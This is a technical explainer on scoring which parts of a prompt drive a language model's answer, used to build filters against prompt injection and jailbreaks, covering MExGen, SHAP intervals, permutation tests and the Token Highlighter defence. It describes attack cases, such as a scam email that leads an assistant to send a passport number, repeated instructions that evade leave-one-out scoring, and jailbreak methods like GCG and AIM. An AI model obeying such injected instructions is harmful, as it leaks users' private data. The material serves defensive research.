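| BART | How likely a second language model would be to write the original answer after reading the new one |
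| SUMM | Almost the same as BART, using a summarisation model |
| Log NLI | The log-odds that one answer implies the other, from a model trained to judge this |
| Log Prob | The average log-probability of the original answer's tokens, given the shortened prompt |

Only Log Prob needs probabilities from the model that wrote the answer. The other five work with text alone.

### How MExGen scores a long prompt

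MExGen first scores whole sentences, then splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those. In the question-answering tests, it split only the top sentence. This avoids many model runs, but if a harmful sentence scores too low in the first round, MExGen never scores its parts.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried three algorithms within this scheme: leave-one-out, C-LIME and L-SHAP. C-LIME removes up to two or three segments at a time and fits a linear model to the results, using about five to ten runs per segment. L-SHAP averages a segment's contributions as the Shapley value does, but removes only that segment and a few of its neighbours. For all three, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of segments.

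C-LIME can miss repeated instructions, just as leave-one-out can. If a prompt contains four copies of an instruction and any one of them triggers the action, C-LIME never removes all four at once, so it finds that none of them has any effect. No scoring function can correct this, because the model's answers do not change.

### How well the rankings agree

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, averaged over 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. DistilBART, a small model, summarized news articles from the XSUM dataset, and C-LIME explained the summaries. Flan-T5-Large answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset, and L-SHAP explained the answers.

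| Pair of scoring functions | News summaries | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| BART and SUMM | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Sim and BERT | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| BERT and Log NLI | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| BERT and SUMM | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| BERT and Log Prob | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SUMM and Log Prob | 0.46 | 0.47 |

If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.75 means about 22% of segment pairs change order between the two rankings, and a correlation of 0.46 means about 34% do.

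The correlation between BERT and SUMM differs between the two settings, which used different algorithms, models and datasets. The difference must come from the task or the model, because it remains when the algorithms are swapped. The correlation on the news summaries is 0.74 with L-SHAP instead of C-LIME, and on the questions it is still 0.83 with C-LIME instead of L-SHAP. Two scoring functions that match closely on one task may therefore not match closely on another.

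Rankings can also differ when two scores use the same model. On the news summaries, SUMM used DistilBART, the model that wrote them, but its rankings had a correlation of only 0.46 with those from Log Prob, which uses DistilBART's log-probabilities. SUMM measures how well the new summary predicts the original one, while Log Prob measures how well the shortened article does.

### Which scoring function is best

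Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the scoring functions by removing the top-ranked segments, up to about 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the answer changed. They plotted the results as perturbation curves, which rise faster when a ranking puts influential text first. Measuring the change also requires a scoring function, so they repeated the test with several.

Rankings generally did best when the same scoring function produced the ranking and measured the change, so a good curve does not show that a scoring function measures the right thing. Log Prob did well whichever function measured the change, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend it when probabilities are available. Among the text-only functions, BERT came closest to Log Prob's results, with Sim about as good and SUMM worse.

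People judged differently in a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, where 57% thought BERT explained the summaries better and 35% chose Log Prob. Monteiro Paes and colleagues caution that the survey measures how accurate an explanation seems, which may differ from how accurate it is.

Dong and colleagues ran a more direct test on two older models, Llama-2 and GPT-3.5. They asked each model whether a sentence was positive or negative, replaced the highest-scoring words with random ones, and counted how often the answer changed. Llama-2's answer changed in 68% of cases when the scores were based on sentence embeddings, 60% when they were based on log-probabilities, and 53% when they were based on word overlap. Log-probabilities did worse than embeddings on this test, contrary to the recommendation for MExGen.

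Log-probabilities had another problem with GPT-3.5, because the service returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens. Dong and colleagues entered a log-probability of 0 for any token missing from the list, which means a probability of 1. If deleting a word made the original answer very unlikely, that answer counted as certain, and the word got a score of 0 or less. The probability of the twentieth token would be a safer substitute, since the missing token cannot be more likely than that.

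### When two scoring functions reverse the top two

Suppose a scam email asks for a user's passport number. One sentence falsely claims that the user has already approved this, and another asks for a formal reply. The assistant answers, "I will send the passport number." If only the false claim is removed, it answers, "I will not send the passport number." If only the request for a formal reply is removed, it answers, "Sure, forwarding your passport details now."

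The first two answers differ by one word, which determines whether the assistant does harm. The third uses different words to describe the same harmful action as the first. The table shows the leave-one-out scores under three scoring functions. The word-count scores are exact, but the embedding scores assume similarities of 0.95 and 0.80 to the original answer because the real values depend on the embedding model.

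| Scoring function | False claim of approval | Request for formality |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of word counts | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings (assumed) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 if the assistant agrees to send the number, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

With either similarity measure, a filter that deletes the top-ranked sentence would remove the request for formality, and the assistant would still send the number. With the third scoring function, the filter would remove the false claim and prevent the harm.

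Log NLI should handle this case better than Sim, because "I will send" does not imply "I will not send". But Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test negated answers separately, so anyone building a filter would have to check this for the model they use.

### Changing only the embedding model

Few studies directly measure how rankings change from one embedding model to another. The closest measurement in the MExGen study is the comparison of Sim and BERT, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.88. Sim and BERT differ in both their embedding models and how they compare texts, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the model.

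Chen and colleagues tried four ways of representing sentences in their prompt-pruning method, from TF-IDF word counts to the embedding model MiniLM. The method performed similarly with MiniLM and word2vec, an older model that embeds single words. But it used these embeddings to represent the input sentences, not to score the answers, and the study measured task performance, which can stay the same when the ranking changes.

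The missing test would take little compute, because software can store every answer and rescore it with a second embedding model without rerunning the language model. Anyone who operates a filter could do this on a few hundred of their own prompts and count how often the top-ranked segment changes.

### What replaces a removed segment

The ranking also depends on whether the software closes the gap left by a removed segment, leaves a placeholder or inserts other words.

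Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, studied this with language models that stand in for customers in market research. The model had to choose between two flights, such as a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. Mohammadi used the log-odds of the two answers as the value and estimated a Shapley value for each of the prompt's 49 words and line breaks. The "attribute share" is the fraction of the total credit, ignoring signs, that goes to the two prices and two travel times.

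For Qwen 3.8 27B, the median attribute share over 16 prompts was 19.1% when underscores replaced missing words and 24.6% when empty strings did. Random tokens gave between 19.4% and 23.3%. Mohammadi concludes that the placeholder barely affects the share. The prices and times get less than half of the credit with every placeholder.

The scores of individual words are much less stable. When Mohammadi switched from underscores to empty strings, only 556 of 784 scores kept the same sign, and the median rank correlation within a prompt was 0.67. With random tokens, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.65. Some of the scores that changed sign were probably near zero, where sampling error alone can reverse them. Even so, a filter that picks out particular words could act quite differently after a change that hardly affects the overall share. Using probabilities or their logarithms instead of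 log-odds mattered less, with a rank correlation of 0.94 in both cases.

The attribute share also depends on how software divides the prompt. When Mohammadi grouped the words into ten phrases, the median share rose to 40.8%, partly because each price or time was now in the same segment as the words around it.

*RIFT* (2026) compared the effects of two replacement words in SQuAD paragraphs. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.67 on one dataset and 0.63 on another. Excluding the answer word and the words linked to the question lowered it to 0.43 and 0.44. A few important words may stand out whatever replaces them, while the order of the rest depends heavily on the replacement.

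MExGen deletes segments. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried having a language model fill the gaps with plausible words, but saw no measurable benefit.

A good way to choose an option for a filter is to match what the filter will do to the text. If it deletes sentences, the scores should measure the effect of deletion. If it replaces them with a notice such as "[removed]", the attribution software should use the same notice. This settles the choice for leave-one-out scores, but Shapley values also depend on prompts with many segments missing, which the filter would never produce.

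### SHAP intervals over possible distributions

In tabular data, the usual way to handle a missing feature is to average over the values it takes in some population. SHAP scores then depend on that population, which the user often knows only roughly. In *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024) calculate the full range of scores a feature could have, called its SHAP interval.

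One of their examples has three yes-or-no features, x, y and z. The classifier accepts a case if at most one feature is "yes", and the case to be explained is "no" on all three. Suppose x and y are each "yes" in half the population. If z is "yes" in three quarters of it, z scores 0.25 and x and y each score 0.19. If z is "yes" in only one quarter, z scores 0.08 and x and y each score 0.15. If z's share is known only to lie between one quarter and three quarters, the SHAP interval is 0.08 to 0.25 for z and 0.15 to 0.19 for x and y. The order reverses when z's share is one half, where all three score 0.17.

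Cifuentes and colleagues assume that the features are independent, so the score changes linearly with each feature's probability when the others stay fixed. Its highest and lowest values therefore occur where every probability is at one end of its range. Eight features give 256 combinations, which a computer can easily check, but the number doubles with each extra feature. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even for decision trees, so a fast method for large numbers of features probably does not exist.

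The intervals for two scores can overlap even when their order is certain, because the same change in the population may raise or lower both scores. Software should therefore check the difference between the two scores under each distribution considered. One feature dominates another if its score is at least as high under all of them. In one case from a test on California housing data, the interval for housing age overlapped those of three other features, but age dominated all three.

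In 20 test cases, Cifuentes and colleagues estimated each feature's probability from five random samples and allowed for an error of one standard deviation in either direction. With samples of 12.8% of the data, the full ranking still depended on the distribution in 10 cases. With samples of 6.4%, the top three depended on it in 4 cases. These counts may be too low, because the true probabilities could lie outside the ranges considered.

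### Why more samples do not help

Using more coalitions reduces sampling error but cannot resolve a disagreement between two scoring functions. Suppose sentence A's true score minus sentence B's is +0.05 under one scoring function and −0.05 under another, and single contributions have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 50 samples per sentence, the standard error of the difference is 0.04, as in the TokenSHAP example, so neither result is clear. With 5,000 it is 0.004, and each difference is more than 12 standard errors from zero. The software would then almost certainly rank A higher under the first scoring function and B higher under the second.

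More data can narrow a SHAP interval because it shows what the population looks like. A filter's designer still has to decide whether the filter should measure similar wording or harmful actions, since no amount of data can settle that.

### Scoring the harm itself

The most useful step is to score the outcome the filter is meant to prevent. For an assistant with access to email, the value could be 1 if it sends the passport number to an outside address and 0 otherwise. If the model's probabilities are available, the log-odds of that action give a finer measure.

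This also avoids a weakness of log-probabilities averaged over a whole answer. Suppose only one token in a 50-token answer determines whether the answer is harmful. Deleting the attacker's sentence lowers that token's log-probability by 5, which makes it about 150 times less likely, but the average falls by only 0.1. Deleting a sentence about style lowers every token's log-probability by 0.2, so the average falls by 0.2 and the style sentence ranks above the attacker's.

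*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found a similar effect in a search for the training documents behind a model's answers. A standard score gave most weight to irrelevant item names, and the correct document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. A score that gave more weight to the tokens that determine the answer ranked it 12th.

A second language model can judge whether a free-text answer is harmful, but its judgements add their own errors. *MaxShapley* (2025) reports that a model judging whole answers can give different scores to answers with similar meanings. Its method instead divides the displayed answer into key points and has the model judge how well each source supports each point, which made the attributions more stable. A filter could likewise have the model judge a narrow question, such as whether the answer reveals a passport number.

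A yes-or-no score can be noisy. If the assistant sends the number in half of all runs, the score has a standard deviation of 0.5. More samples do reduce the standard error here, but this score needs about 11 times as many answers as a similarity score with a standard deviation of 0.15 to reach the same standard error.

### Acting only when the choices agree

Even with a good scoring function, the ranking can depend on other choices. Mohammadi's log-odds measured exactly the decision of interest, but the ranking still changed with the replacement text. A filter designed to be cautious can compute the ranking under every reasonably defensible choice and act only on orderings that hold under all of them.

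Three acceptable scoring functions and two acceptable replacements, for example, would give six rankings. If the scoring functions need only the text of the model's answers, all three can use the same answers, so producing six rankings takes only twice as many model runs as producing one. The software should compare the order of segments rather than the raw scores, because a difference of 0.2 in cosine similarity does not mean the same thing as a difference of 0.2 in log-odds.

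Each ranking still has sampling error. The software can run the StableSHAP section's test for the top segment on each of the six rankings and act only if the same segment passes every time. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because all six must succeed, but the filter acts less often. If each test had an 80% chance of confirming a real lead and the tests were independent, all six would succeed only 26% of the time. The actual figure would be higher, because rankings based on the same answers share much of their random error.

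Agreement among scoring functions is weak evidence if they all have the same flaw. Sim and BERT produce very similar rankings, but both could miss a negation. A designer can check for such flaws beforehand with two kinds of answer pairs: those that use almost the same words but differ in safety, and those that use different words for the same action. A scoring function that rates the first kind as more alike than the second should not count towards the agreement.

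## Distribution-based perturbation analysis: testing whether a removal changes the answer

A filter's designer may also want to know whether removing a segment changes the answer at all. If the model answers differently after the software deletes a sentence, the deletion may have caused the change, or the model may have given a different answer the second time even with the same prompt. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test called distribution-based perturbation analysis to distinguish these two cases. The test needs only the text of the answers and works for any change to a prompt, including a deletion.

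### How the test works

The software draws $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ answers to the changed one. It turns each answer into an embedding and calculates two sets of cosine similarities. The first set, $P_0$, covers every pair of original answers and measures how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The second set, $P_1$, compares every original answer with every answer to the changed prompt. With five answers per group, $P_0$ contains 10 similarities and $P_1$ contains 25.

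If the change had no effect, the two sets should look alike. Rauba and colleagues mostly measure the difference between them with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\omega = \tfrac12 \sum_x P_0(x)\log\frac{P_0(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac12 \sum_x P_1(x)\log\frac{P_1(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P_0+P_1)$$

$\omega$ is 0 when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they do not overlap. In small samples, chance alone makes $\omega$ greater than 0, so the software must estimate how large it would be if there were no real effect.

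A permutation test provides this comparison. The software pools all $2k$ answers, splits them at random into two new groups of $k$, and calculates $\omega$ again. If the change had no effect, it makes no difference which prompt an answer came from, so the real split should look like any other. After $B$ random splits, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

where $b$ is the number of random splits with an $\omega$ at least as large as the real one. The random splits reuse the same answers, so they require no further model calls.

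The formula adds 1 to both numbers to count the real split. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn that without this addition some p-values are exactly 0 and remain significant after any correction for multiple tests. With 100 random splits, an irrelevant segment would get a p-value of 0 about once in 101 tests. If the tests were independent, a prompt with 20 irrelevant segments would have at least one such p-value about 18% of the time. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if the random splits differ from each other and from the real one.

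### Why the software shuffles answers and not similarities

*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), an earlier description of the method, shuffled the similarities instead of the answers. The 2025 paper shuffles the answers because the similarities are correlated. For example, with five answers per group, one odd original answer affects 4 of the 10 similarities in $P_0$ and 5 of the 25 in $P_1$.

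Shuffling the 35 similarities treats them as 35 separate pieces of evidence. There are more than 183 million ways to divide 35 numbers into groups of 10 and 25, but only 252 ways to divide ten answers into two groups of five. The resulting p-value can therefore be far smaller than ten answers can justify.

The error is easiest to calculate for a simpler test that compares the average similarity in the two sets. In the worst case, the similarity of two answers depends only on how typical each one is. A test at the 5% level would then give a false positive about 10% of the time with five answers per group and 27% of the time with ten. More answers make the problem worse because the number of similarities grows with the square of the number of answers.

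### The case studies

In the first case study, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction to play a role. They expected four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, to leave the answers unchanged, and four other roles (comedian, robot from the future, child and reviewer for an AI conference) to change them. The table counts the roles that had a significant effect at the 5% level.

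| Model | Medical roles | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Six other small models | 7 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, but Llama 3.1 8B, which they class as smaller, did as well as GPT-3.5. They do not state how many answers they drew per prompt or test how the results change with that number. Some of their p-values are below 0.001, which suggests at least seven answers per group.

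The second study asked models for advice on preventing heart disease, based on British guidelines. The advice should change when a relevant detail about the patient changes, such as a cholesterol level that puts them in a different risk group, but not when an irrelevant one does, such as their name. A conference presentation by Rauba and colleagues gives the results as an AUC, the probability that a relevant change gets a lower p-value than an irrelevant one. Chance is 0.5, and the AUC was 0.65 for Mistral 7B, 0.56 for Phi-3 mini and 0.43 for MagicPrompt.

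When Rauba and colleagues allowed false alarms on 5% of irrelevant changes to the input, the test detected 23% of relevant changes with the best model and 4% with GPT-3.5. When they allowed false alarms on only 1%, the best detection rate was 5%. These are weak results for using the test in a filter. The study cannot show whether the test missed real changes in the models' advice or the models failed to change their advice when they should have.

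The third study kept the prompt fixed and compared other models' answers with GPT-4's. Only Llama 3.1 8B and the very small SmolLM differed significantly (p = 0.02 for both). GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a p-value of 0.10, and MagicPrompt, which writes prompts for image generators, had 0.37. These two models almost certainly do not answer health questions the way GPT-4 does, so the test must have missed real differences. The p-values are identical to those in the 2024 paper, although the description of the shuffling changed. Either the original software already shuffled answers, or nobody recalculated the numbers.

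### Effect size and p-value

The effect size is the value of $\omega$ for the real split, and the same effect size can be significant in one case and not in another. In the first case study, the child role had an $\omega$ of 0.27 with both GPT-2 and GPT-4, but was significant only with GPT-2. For GPT-4, even the medical roles had values between 0.20 and 0.25, and none were significant. A value of 0.2 may therefore be mostly due to chance, so it helps to report the average $\omega$ of the random splits next to the real one.

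With enough answers, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a small Llama model whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, using two versions of the question that differed in trivial details such as the full stops in "R.A.". The model said yes 87.0% of the time to one version and 94.8% to the other. With 168,700 answers to each version, the p-value was practically 0. About 210 answers to each would detect this difference 80% of the time.

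A large $\omega$ does not necessarily mean a large change in meaning either, because the divergence measures overlap, not distance. If all similarities in $P_0$ are 0.99 and all those in $P_1$ are 0.97, the distributions do not overlap and $\omega$ is at its maximum, just as it would be if those in $P_1$ were 0.10. (This does not hold if the software groups similarities into ranges and 0.99 and 0.97 fall into the same one.) A filter should also report something easier to interpret, such as how often the assistant takes the harmful action with and without the segment.

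Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that the comparison should include harmless edits as well as repeated runs. They took 100 patient descriptions and changed them in four ways, for example by swapping the patient's gender or adding uncertain phrases. Two Llama models then answered three questions about the care each patient needed, ten times per prompt. In 14 of the 24 combinations of change, question and model, the answers changed by more than repeated runs of the same prompt would explain.

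Yang and colleagues then compared the same changes with paraphrases that altered a similar share of the words. Twelve of the 14 effects no longer stood out. Part of this drop may be because the second comparison used different statistics and a stricter test. Still, a filter could use the same idea by comparing the effect of deleting a suspicious sentence with the effect of deleting harmless sentences of similar length.

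Acharyya and colleagues compare the changed prompt with harmless rewordings of the original. For yes-or-no answers, their software estimates the rate of "yes" for several rewordings and finds the one whose rate is closest to the changed prompt's. It reports a difference only if even this smallest gap is large enough. Adding more rewordings makes real effects harder to detect, because a noisy estimate for one of them may be close to the changed prompt's rate by chance.

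### How much the result depends on the settings

The choice of embedding affects significance and can also reorder segments (see the MExGen section). Rauba and colleagues repeated the role experiment with four embedding models. Three of the eight roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's Ada, while all eight, including the four medical ones, did with Jasper, Stella and Kalm. With these last three models, the child and comedian roles had the largest effects, which they take as a sign of consistency. But a filter that acted on significance would treat five of the eight roles differently depending on whether it used Ada or one of the other models.

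The measure of difference matters just as much. Two of the eight roles were significant under the Jensen-Shannon divergence, three under each of two other measures, and all eight under each of three versions of energy distance. Rauba and colleagues describe the decisions as consistent across measures, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

Effects were also harder to detect in long prompts. With prompts of 800 or 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect. Security filters often check much longer prompts, such as an inbox or a set of web pages.

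### Testing 20 segments

Suppose a filter tests each of 20 segments by deleting it. If no segment affects the answer and the tests are independent, testing at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 64% of the time. Rauba and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the family-wise error rate at 0.05, the filter should treat a segment's effect as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

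With few answers, no segment can reach this threshold. Ten answers can be split into two groups of five in only 252 ways, and the real split is one of them, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. The result could therefore be non-significant even if the deleted sentence causes every harmful answer.

| Answers per group | Possible splits | Smallest p-value | Model calls for 20 segments |
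|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 84 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0040 | 105 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0011 | 126 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000005 | 210 |

The call counts assume that all 20 tests use the same set of answers to the full prompt. With six answers per group, that means 6 calls for the full prompt and 120 for the shortened ones. Drawing new full-prompt answers for each test would take 240 calls in total. Sharing the answers makes the tests dependent, but the Bonferroni correction remains valid.

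Six answers per group are enough only if the effect is nearly perfect. Suppose an assistant sends a passport number in all six runs with the full prompt and in none after a deletion. If the similarity is 1 for the same action and 0 for different ones, the real split and the one with the two groups exchanged both have the largest possible $\omega$. The p-value is 2/924, or 0.0022, which is just significant. If the assistant still sends the number once after the deletion, seven of the 924 splits have an $\omega$ at least as large as the real one's, and the p-value of 0.0076 is not significant. With ten answers per group, the result stays significant even if the assistant still sends the number in three of the ten runs after the deletion.

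The software also needs at least 399 random splits to get a p-value as low as 0.0025. When only 252 splits are possible, it should check them all. If it drew 399 at random, with repeats allowed, it would miss the real split about 20% of the time and could then report a p-value of 0.0025 for a result whose p-value across all 252 splits is 0.004.

Rauba and colleagues also give a rule for how the number of answers should grow with the number of tests $m$:

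$$k \propto \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/(2m)} + z_{1-\beta}}{\omega}\right)^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the family-wise error rate, $\beta$ is the accepted rate of missed effects, and $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, going from one test to 20 takes about 1.9 times as many answers. The rule gives only this ratio, so the number of answers needed for one test must come from experiment.

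A filter could make fewer calls by using attribution scores to pick the three most suspicious segments and testing only those. The significance threshold would be 0.0167, which a test with five answers per group can reach, so the tests would take 20 calls in addition to those for the scores. The tests need new answers because the filter chose these segments for their large effects in the earlier ones.

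### When a real effect goes undetected

A non-significant result can mean that the segment has no effect, that there were too few answers, or that the embedding missed the change. Rauba and colleagues state that the test detects only differences that appear in the similarities.

The test can also miss a change because of how it compares answers. Suppose the assistant sends the passport number in 5 of 10 runs with the full prompt and in none after a deletion. Two runs with the full prompt match about half the time, and so do an original run and a run after the deletion. The two sets of similarities are almost the same, and the p-value is about 0.65. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions, gives 0.033 for the same 20 runs.

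The test misses this change because it never compares the new answers with each other. That comparison would reveal the change in the assistant's behaviour, since the new answers all match. Larger samples do not help when the original rate is exactly one half. For a filter that checks for a particular action, it is better to count how often the action occurs and compare the rates before and after the removal.

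### Why a significant result does not mean harm

The test checks for any change in the answers, good or bad. In the earlier example of a colleague who writes "please reply to my new address instead", deleting the sentence would change the recipient in every run and give the smallest possible p-value. Deleting a security warning could also give a highly significant result, because the assistant might then obey an attacker it would otherwise have ignored.

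A deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a passage about John and Charlie in which "He" refers to Charlie. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. This new meaning might change the answer, even if the deleted sentence had little influence of its own.

Before deleting a segment, the software has to check what changes in the model's answers when the segment is left out. For example, it could test whether the rate of one specific unauthorised action falls.

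### Redundant segments

Like a leave-one-out score, the test can miss an instruction that an attacker has repeated. If deleting one copy doesn't change the distribution of answers, a result of no effect is correct, and sampling more answers will not help detect the instruction.

Repetition is common in ordinary documents too. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents in which, for example, the text repeats a number from a chart. They masked the passage or chart that a benchmark lists as the evidence, then every copy they had found. Across four models, when a copy was present, between 41% and 56% of correct answers stayed correct after the first step but not after the second. With GPT-6.1 Sol, 94% of 32 correct answers stayed correct after the listed evidence was masked, and 53% did after every known copy was masked. Those 53% may come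 from the model's own knowledge, a good guess or copies that nobody found.

Yuan and colleagues separate three easily confused questions. Masking one passage tests whether that passage is necessary, and masking every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on that fact. Neither test can show which copy the model used.

Deleting segments in pairs would catch an instruction that appears twice, but it takes many more model calls. With 20 segments, testing every segment and every pair means 210 tests, each with a significance threshold of about 0.00024. This requires eight answers per group, or 1,688 calls, and would still miss an instruction that appears three times. Finding segments that contain the same request and deleting them together takes fewer calls. In tests on three models, masking the copies that software found achieved 78% of the additional effect of masking all known copies.

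The software can also run the test in reverse, starting from a prompt without any of the suspicious segments and adding one at a time. Each copy of a repeated instruction would then trigger the action by itself. But this version would miss the three-part payment email, where no part has any effect alone. A filter would have to run both tests to catch both cases.

A model that remembers a fact can give the same answer even after every copy of the fact is deleted from its input. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact in all the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original fact, they concluded that it had answered from memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify, depending on the model. Leave-one-out scores were poor at telling these claims from those that came from the passages,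 with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.67. Memory should matter less for attacks, since an assistant is unlikely to know an attacker's address without reading it.

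## Token Highlighter: weakening the highest-scoring tokens

Token Highlighter, by Hu and colleagues, defends chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. A successful jailbreak often gets the model to start its answer with an agreeing phrase such as "Sure, here's". Token Highlighter therefore looks for the tokens that most affect how likely the model is to agree, and weakens them before the model answers.

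### How the defence works

The software scores each token by the length of its gradient, as the first section explained, using "Sure, I'd like to help you with this" as the agreeing reply. It then takes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the prompt's $n$ tokens, starting with the highest score, and shrinks their embeddings:

$$x_i' = \begin{cases}\beta x_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is among the top } \alpha n\\ x_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

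Hu and colleagues tested two small models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. They set $\alpha$ to 0.25 for both, and $\beta$ to 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for LLaMA-2. They treat $\beta = 0$ as equivalent to deleting the token, although a token with an embedding of zero still takes up a position in the prompt.

### Results on attacks and ordinary prompts

The researchers rewrote 100 harmful requests with six jailbreak methods, giving 600 attacks on each model. The attack success rate is the share of answers that a safety classifier labeled unsafe. To measure the effect on ordinary prompts, they ran the models on the 805 instructions of the AlpacaEval benchmark. The win rate is how often GPT-4 rated these answers above those of an older model.

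| Defence | Vicuna: attack success | Vicuna: win rate | LLaMA-2: attack success | LLaMA-2: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 77.2% | 11.5% | 76.3% |
| Token Highlighter | 14.2% | 69.8% | 1.8% | 74.7% |
| Weakening random tokens | 55.0% | 74.3% | 3.0% | 77.5% |
| Gradient Cuff | 40.8% | 73.8% | 1.7% | 74.1% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 13.2% | 30.1% | 0.3% | 32.5% |

Gradient Cuff, an earlier method by the same researchers, detects and rejects jailbreaks. Semantic Smoothing combines the model's answers to many summarised copies of the prompt. The main text of the Token Highlighter paper gives Gradient Cuff's success rate on Vicuna as 24.3%, but the rates for the six attacks in the appendix average 40.8%.

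On Vicuna, weakening the highest-scoring tokens stopped far more attacks than weakening random ones, so the scores clearly helped. On LLaMA-2, 11 of the 600 attacks succeeded with Token Highlighter and 18 with random weakening, a difference that could be due to chance.

Vicuna's win rate fell by 7.4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points if the two sets of answers are independent, so the loss is probably real. The 1.6-point loss on LLaMA-2 could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues suggest that the choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may matter more for ordinary prompts than which tokens the software weakens. However, weakening the top-scoring tokens instead of random ones gave a win rate 4.5 points lower on Vicuna and 2.8 points lower on LLaMA-2, possibly because tokens with large gradients are important in harmless prompts too.

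The next table shows the attack success rate and win rate on Vicuna for different settings.

| Share of tokens weakened | $\beta = 0.3$ | $\beta = 0.4$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14.2% / 69.8% | 46.3% / 75.1% | 59.7% / 77.2% |
| 50% | 8.0% / 58.8% | 33.5% / 73.3% | 54.5% / 75.7% |
| 75% | 9.7% / 46.4% | 21.0% / 69.1% | 50.7% / 75.6% |

A small change in $\beta$ can matter as much as the choice of tokens. With a share of 25%, raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.4 more than tripled the attack success rate. For AIM, a jailbreak that uses a fixed role-play script, the rate rose from 5% to 85%, the same as with no defence. Hu and colleagues chose $\beta$ to balance the two rates, but they do not describe using a separate set of prompts for this. The results at the chosen settings may therefore somewhat overstate how well the defence works.

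They also tested attackers who knew about the defence. On Vicuna, this knowledge raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points for GCG, which adds an optimised string of odd tokens to the request, and by 4 points for TAP, which rewrites the request in ordinary language. The researchers call the increases minor, but GCG's rate rose from only 14%.

### Why an exact score is still uncertain

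A gradient score has no sampling error because the software calculates it directly, without sampling coalitions or answers. A second run gives the same score apart from tiny rounding differences, so a confidence interval based on repeated runs would have almost no width, and tests of a top-K set like those in the StableSHAP section would have no random variation to measure. The ranking can still change with the chosen reply, the model and the wording of the prompt.

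Hu and colleagues tried three agreeing replies, including just "Here is", and the attack success rate on Vicuna stayed between 14.2% and 14.5%. The choice of reply therefore made little difference to the average, but Token Highlighter could weaken different tokens in a given prompt depending on the reply and still stop about the same number of attacks. Counting how many of the weakened tokens stay the same across replies would be a better check.

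The right settings also depend on the model. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ cut the attack success rate by more than four fifths on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat but by less than a fifth on Vicuna, even though Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2. Anyone who updates a protected model should test the settings again.

Small changes in wording can alter every gradient, because the model processes each token in the context of the others. They can also change how many tokens the software weakens. If a user adds "thank you very much" to a 20-token request and each word is one token, the top quarter grows from five tokens to six.

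As with the choice of scoring function, a cautious defence could repeat the calculation with several replies that agree to the request and with harmless rewordings of the prompt, then weaken only the tokens that score in the top quarter every time.

### Every prompt has a top quarter

Because Token Highlighter selects a fixed share of tokens, it always selects some, even in a harmless prompt. In an eight-token question, it selects two. Hu and colleagues found that the highest-scoring tokens in harmless prompts were often words like "How" and "Please", or punctuation such as question marks.

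Token Highlighter weakens a question mark if it is among the highest-scoring tokens. IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* demonstrates how to use the method to inspect jailbreak prompts, where a wrong highlight does less damage because a person can ignore it.

A cutoff on the score itself could leave harmless prompts unchanged, but only if gradients were comparable between prompts. A long prompt might have smaller gradients than a short one for reasons unrelated to an attack.

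### Two nearly tied tokens at the cutoff

Suppose a harmless 20-token request includes the words "do not send the report today", and Token Highlighter selects the five highest-scoring tokens. The word "not" ranks fifth with a score of 0.412, and "today" ranks sixth with 0.408. Computing the scores from a different agreeing reply could easily swap their ranks.

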